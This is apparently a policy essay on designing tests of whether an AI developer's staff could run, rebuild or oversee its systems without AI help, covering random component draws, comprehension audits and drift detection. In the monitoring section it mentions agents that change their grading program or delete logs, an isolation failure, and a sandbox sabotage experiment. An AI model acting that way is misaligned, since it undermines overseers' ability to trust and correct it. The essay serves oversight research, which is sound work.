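The register lists every component the claim covers, with a task for each. "Training" is too vague an entry, because a team could satisfy it by starting a run. "Find out why scores collapsed in a run you have not seen" is much harder to weaken. The developer and an outside evaluator should agree on the list before either knows what the first test will include. The developer can add components as its systems change, but removing one counts as an exclusion.

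Someone also has to identify the hard components. The evaluator could survey engineers anonymously about which tasks they would least like to do without AI. In METR's study, reluctance to do tasks without AI kept them out of the data, but here it would help the evaluator find the hard ones.

The withdrawal boundary should stay at the same level from one test to the next, and telling staff to respect it is not enough. In *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026), Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues had 1,174 adults in Argentina solve a business problem online, some with an AI assistant and some without. They told everyone not to seek outside help, but 31% of the group without the assistant left the task page while working. The researchers had saved each answer every minute, so they could check the answers of those who left for chatbot text or sudden jumps in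 length. They estimated that 13% of the group without the assistant had used AI.

The estimate could be too high, since some people may have pasted in their own notes, or too low, since others may have retyped an AI's answer from a phone. If each engineer in a team of eight had the same 13% chance of using AI, at least one would do so about 67% of the time. But engineers with an observer in the room would probably use AI less often than strangers earning up to $18 on a website.

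People also break the rule by accident. *ChatGPT* (2026) describes an experiment in which ten programmers worked on unfamiliar code, five of them without AI. One of those five twice opened an AI search overview by mistake. In *Echoes of AI* (2025), a study of how easily developers can maintain AI-assisted code, a participant in the no-AI group admitted in the exit questionnaire to using AI.

Software can enforce part of the ban on AI help. The interface in *ChatGPT, what am I missing?* (2026), an experiment on negotiation, blocked copying and pasting during the task and ended the session after three attempts to capture the screen. An AI developer couldn't ban pasting, because its engineers need to copy and paste their own code, but it could suspend their accounts on every AI system, block network access to outside chatbots and log whatever still got through.

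Chan and colleagues suggest measuring how companies use their chips with software that labels each job on a computing cluster by purpose. The same labels would show whether an AI grader had run during a level 4 test. They also warn that a company's written list of what its AI systems may do can differ from practice, for example if exceptions are easy to get. The evaluator should therefore compare the written boundary with the logs and report every breach, including accidental ones.

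### Drawing the components at random

Suppose the register has ten components, two of them hard, and each test covers three that a computer draws at random.

Chance of drawing no hard component: (8 × 7 × 6) ÷ (10 × 9 × 8) ≈ 47%

Chance of drawing at least one: 100% − 47% ≈ 53%

Chance of drawing at least one over four independent tests: 1 − 0.47⁴ ≈ 95%

A developer that chooses which three components to test can leave out both hard ones every time. In the earlier example, staff had a 98% chance of success on an easy component and 40% on a hard one. If they chose three easy components, they would pass one test 94% of the time and four in a row 78% of the time. If the three were drawn at random, the same staff would pass one test about 63% of the time and four in a row 16% of the time, assuming each attempt is independent.

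Random draws don't guarantee that every component gets tested. Over four tests, the chance that each of the two hard components comes up at least once is only 57%. Bodkin and colleagues, whose comprehension audits have a similar problem, suggest that auditors choose some work because it looks risky and the rest at random. They would report the two groups separately, because only the randomly chosen work can show a trend. In a reconstitution test, the evaluator could choose one component and let the computer draw the other two.

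The developer must not be able to reject a draw. If it could ask for one redraw when a hard component came up, its chance of avoiding hard components would rise from 47% to 72%.

A small budget can have the same effect. At the earlier costs of 1 unit for an easy component and 16 for a hard one, a developer with 8 units cannot test any draw that includes a hard component, which rules out 53% of draws. Three random components cost 12 units on average, so the developer would need to budget about that much per test and keep a reserve for draws that cost 18 or 33. It could also agree beforehand to test expensive components in one of the cheaper formats, such as restarting a run from a checkpoint.

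### Notice, staff and grading

A test can come at short notice without interrupting a launch. Managers could know that a test will take place within the next three months and rule out a limited number of weeks before releases. The team would learn the date and the components two days beforehand, which is enough time to hand over urgent work but not to relearn a system.

The rule also needs a consequence for delay. Under the comprehension-audit proposal, if the audit meeting doesn't happen within the time allowed, the work goes on hold until it does. If a developer faced a similar hold for missing a reconstitution test, it would have little to gain by postponing one.

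The evaluator should draw the team from everyone the claim covers. For a rebuild test, it could reserve one place for an author of the original system, since at least one would probably still work for the developer. For a diagnosis test, it should leave authors off the team, because whoever is on call has to handle a fault at night. New staff need some time before they enter the draw. Bodkin and colleagues suggest that two months is a reasonable time for people who take over an important system from a departed expert to show that they understand it.

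The outside grader should write down the pass mark and the permitted hints before anyone draws the team. Two graders could score the work separately and then compare their scores. Bodkin and colleagues would want auditors in a pilot of the comprehension audits to agree on at least 90% of their ratings. They prefer to decide staff appeals mainly from the original meeting, because a second one would give the team more time to prepare.

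Recordings would help settle disputes about both the grade and the boundary. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, watched the screen recordings of all 52 participants in their main study. A two-week test would produce far more footage per person, so a grader would probably watch the stages where the team got stuck and a random sample of the rest.

### Comprehension audits

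The comprehension audits already combine several of these rules, though they examine a different ability. Auditors first choose a contribution, such as a finished experiment or a change to the training recipe. The people who directed the work are responsible for all of it, however much of it AI did. The auditors study the code and records without telling them, then call them to a meeting at short notice.

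The meeting lasts about ninety minutes and resembles a doctoral oral exam. Staff may use software, including AI assistants, to find and display their work, but not to analyse it or generate answers. Between them they must be able to explain how the system works, why they designed it that way and how it can fail. They don't have to explain why a trained model behaves as it does, since nobody in the field can fully do that.

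Bodkin and colleagues illustrate the method with an invented case, which Claude drafted and they edited. A team has built a program that runs many training experiments and automatically passes along the model with the best score. The team members explain the design well. When someone asks what happens if a run stops early, the team lead says the program leaves it out of the ranking. But a colleague opens the code and finds that the program fills in the missing scores with the median of the completed runs, so an unfinished run could win. Nobody in the room knows whether that has happened.

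That team fails, even though colleagues had reviewed every code change on time. The possible grades are a pass, a conditional pass and a failure. A team with a gap in a less important area gets a conditional pass and must fix the gap by a deadline, while a single critical gap means failure. A failure halts releases, including those for internal use.

The number of audits a company needs depends on how much of its work would fail. If auditors choose work at random and a share f of it would fail, the chance of finding at least one failure in n audits is 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ.

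| Share of work that would fail | Audits for a 90% chance of finding a failure | Audits for a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 9 | 17 |
| 10% | 22 | 44 |
| 5% | 45 | 90 |

Seventeen audits without a failure would be strong evidence that the failure rate is below 25%, but not that it is close to zero. If 5% of a company's work would fail, 17 audits would still find no failures about 42% of the time.

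A company could realistically hold 17 short meetings in a quarter, but not 17 rebuild tests. The proposed pilot of 22 audits over three months would take about 1,000 hours of auditors' time and 150 hours of staff time, not counting initial preparation and access. Those 150 hours are less than four person-weeks, while the two-day test of a 1,000-person company would take 400 person-weeks.

The audits take little effort because they test whether people understand their work, not whether they could rebuild it. Shen and Tamkin also left code writing out of the quiz they gave their programmers, partly because people can easily correct syntax errors with an AI query or a web search. That makes sense for most jobs, but staff in a reconstitution test have to write code without AI.

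A failed audit would be clearer evidence against the run claim than against the rebuild claim, because a team that doesn't understand the current system might still be able to write a simpler one. A developer could use the audits to decide which components most need a practical test.

Nobody had piloted the audits when Bodkin and colleagues published the proposal, and they call their grading rules immature. They also recognise that if a pilot found no gaps, staff might understand their work or the audits might be too weak to show otherwise. To tell which, the pilot could include a few engineers who had never worked on the contribution, without telling the auditors. If those engineers passed as often as the people responsible for it, the audit would be too easy.

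Bodkin and colleagues themselves worry that competition would lead developers to gradually weaken the audits. They argue that independent auditors and public reports would reduce this risk, and that a company's leaders have their own reasons to keep understanding what it builds. They also point to promises by Anthropic and OpenAI to admit embedded evaluators. They think the strongest protection would be an outside requirement that binds all competitors. This is their most convincing point, because public reports could reveal that a developer had weakened its audits but could not stop it from doing so.

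### What the code-review figures add

Bodkin and colleagues also looked for signs that people are paying less attention to code. They studied 2,135 public repositories from 224 organisations that develop AI, comparing the first quarter of 2024 with the nine months to June 2026. Among 337 regular contributors, the median amount of code submitted per quarter rose by 183%.

Someone other than the author still formally reviewed about 80% of the changes that showed no sign of AI use. But by June 2026, reviewers were leaving 54% fewer comments per thousand lines on these changes than in early 2024. On changes with detectable AI use, the rate was 64% below that early 2024 level.

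Much of this decline comes from the size of the changes. The study's monthly counts imply that the average reviewed change without detectable AI use grew from about 370 lines to about 600. Comments per change fell by about a quarter, from roughly 1.45 to 1.1. This is less dramatic than the first decline, but still a reason for concern.

The study also followed 42 accounts that submit very large numbers of changes. People reviewed about half of those changes in early 2024, but only 20% by June 2026. The share in June was still 44% in repositories that were active in every quarter studied, so a changing mix of projects caused much of the fall.

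These figures have other limits. A reviewer may read code carefully without commenting, and many uses of AI leave no trace in a repository. Work inside frontier developers may get more or less review than public projects do. Even a perfect measure of review would not show whether the reviewers could work without AI, so the data support the case for checking people directly but can't replace a test.

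### Exclusions with a good reason

Some components should stay out of a live test because including them would do harm or cost too much. A developer may leave out others because it fears staff would fail on them. To tell the two apart, an evaluator can ask whether the developer would still exclude the component if it were certain that staff would pass.

| Reason for leaving a component out | Would the reason hold if staff were certain to pass? | What to do |
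|---|---|---|
| Switching off an AI monitor could let an agent do damage | Yes | Test on an isolated copy |
| A full training run would cost hundreds of millions of dollars | Yes | Run a smaller test and narrow the claim |
| The company will replace the component next month | Yes, but only once | Put the replacement in the next test |
| Nobody finished the task last time | No | Keep it and allow more time |
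| The only engineer who understands it is on leave | No | Keep it, because the test should reveal this dependence |

The developer has to publish its exclusions before the draw, or it could find a reason to exclude whatever comes up. Even a justified exclusion makes the test much weaker. If the developer removes one of the two hard components from the register of ten, the chance that a draw of three includes a hard one falls from 53% to 33%, and if it removes both, the chance falls to zero.

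A developer that excludes a component from the test for a good reason therefore still has to narrow its claim. For example, "our staff could rebuild our models" would become "our staff could rebuild everything except the data filters, which we have not tested". If the developer keeps the original claim, the test has drifted, even though the reason for the exclusion was good. The developer should also set a date by which it will reconsider each exclusion.

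Bodkin and colleagues build a similar safeguard into their audits. Auditors who decide not to hold an audit must report their evidence and reasons, and a review board tracks how often this happens. They can't skip audits of work selected to meet a required random sample. A reconstitution test could have the same rule, so that testers could remove a component from the draw only because of a new danger.

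A detailed list of exclusions might show an attacker where a developer is weakest. The developer could give the evaluator its full reasons for each exclusion and publish only the component's name and the type of reason. But it should always disclose how many components it left out and how many of those were hard.

### Testing people without switching off the monitor

AI monitoring is the clearest case for testing on a copy. If a developer switched off its AI monitor during a live training run to see whether people could do the monitor's job, agents could damage the run or other systems before anyone noticed.

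The developer can instead test staff in four steps:

1. Engineers copy a late checkpoint, the training code and several days of agents' records to machines with no connection to the live cluster, the internet or the company's passwords. The monitor on the live run stays on.
2. The evaluator plants known problems in the copy. One record might show an agent changing the program that grades it, and another might show an agent deleting a log.
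3. Staff restart the copied run and read the records without AI assistance, and decide what they would stop.
4. The evaluator compares their decisions with the list of planted problems and with what the AI monitor flags in the same records.

Replaying saved records is safer than running live agents on the copy, because isolation can fail, as it did at OpenAI in July 2026.

Such a test can be small. If staff need ten minutes per record, 200 records take about 33 hours, or roughly a day for four people. If the evaluator plants 20 problems and the team finds 15, the measured detection rate is 75%, but with so few problems the true rate could plausibly be from about 50% to 90%. Repeating the test with new records would give a better estimate.

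Chan and colleagues propose a related experiment, in which a company instructs an AI system to sabotage research in a sandbox and counts how often its oversight catches the attempts. They accept that the sandbox makes the test less realistic. Staff who read 200 records on a copy of the system know that nothing is at stake and never face the volume of a live system. The developer could claim that its staff recognise most of the planted problems in a sample, but not that they could take over monitoring from the AI.

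### How an outsider could see drift

Outsiders can notice drift without seeing any code if the developer publishes four figures after every test: the share of hard components the test covered, the days of notice, the share of staff who were authors, and the number of exclusions carried over from the previous test. The table shows three successive tests at an imaginary developer that makes the same rebuild claim each time.

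| Measure | First test | Second test | Third test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard components covered | 2 of 2 | 1 of 2 | 0 of 2 |
| Days of notice | 2 | 10 | 30 |
| Authors on the team | 0 of 8 | 1 of 8 | 3 of 8 |
| Exclusions carried over | None | 1 | 3 |
| Result | Failed | Passed | Passed |

Staff may have improved after the first test, as the last row suggests. But the other four rows show that the test became much easier, so the two passes are little evidence of improvement.

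Some changes could be due to chance. A random draw of three components misses both hard ones 47% of the time, so one test without them is little evidence that anyone left them out on purpose. Four such tests in a row would happen by chance only about 5% of the time. Staffing can look suspicious after a single test. If three of a company's 200 engineers wrote the original system, a random team of eight would include all three about once in 23,000 draws, so such a team is enough to show that somebody chose it.

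A developer that runs only a few small tests a year should publish how much notice it gave before each one. Bodkin and colleagues recommend publishing the median time between requesting an audit and holding it, along with the 95th percentile, which only the slowest 5% exceed. But with so few tests, reporting a typical notice of two days could hide a month's warning before the hardest test.

Some exclusions can reasonably return every year. For example, a developer may never be able to switch off its live monitor safely, and it can keep excluding the monitor indefinitely if it tests staff on a copy and limits its claim accordingly. A repeated exclusion is a warning sign when the developer gives the same reason, runs no substitute test, and keeps its claim as broad as before.

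A developer could also make the figures look better by changing what goes into them. If it stopped calling diagnosis a hard component, coverage could rise from one of two components to one of one without any change in the test. The evaluator should calculate coverage twice, once with the original register and once with the current one. None of the four figures would show a change in the withdrawal level or the pass mark, so the developer should publish the level and the mark beside the figures.

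Chan and colleagues warn that outsiders may find it hard to verify figures that AI companies collect about themselves, and suggest that independent third parties help corroborate them. An embedded evaluator could check the four figures against the record of the draw, the date of the announcement, the code's history and the previous list of exclusions.
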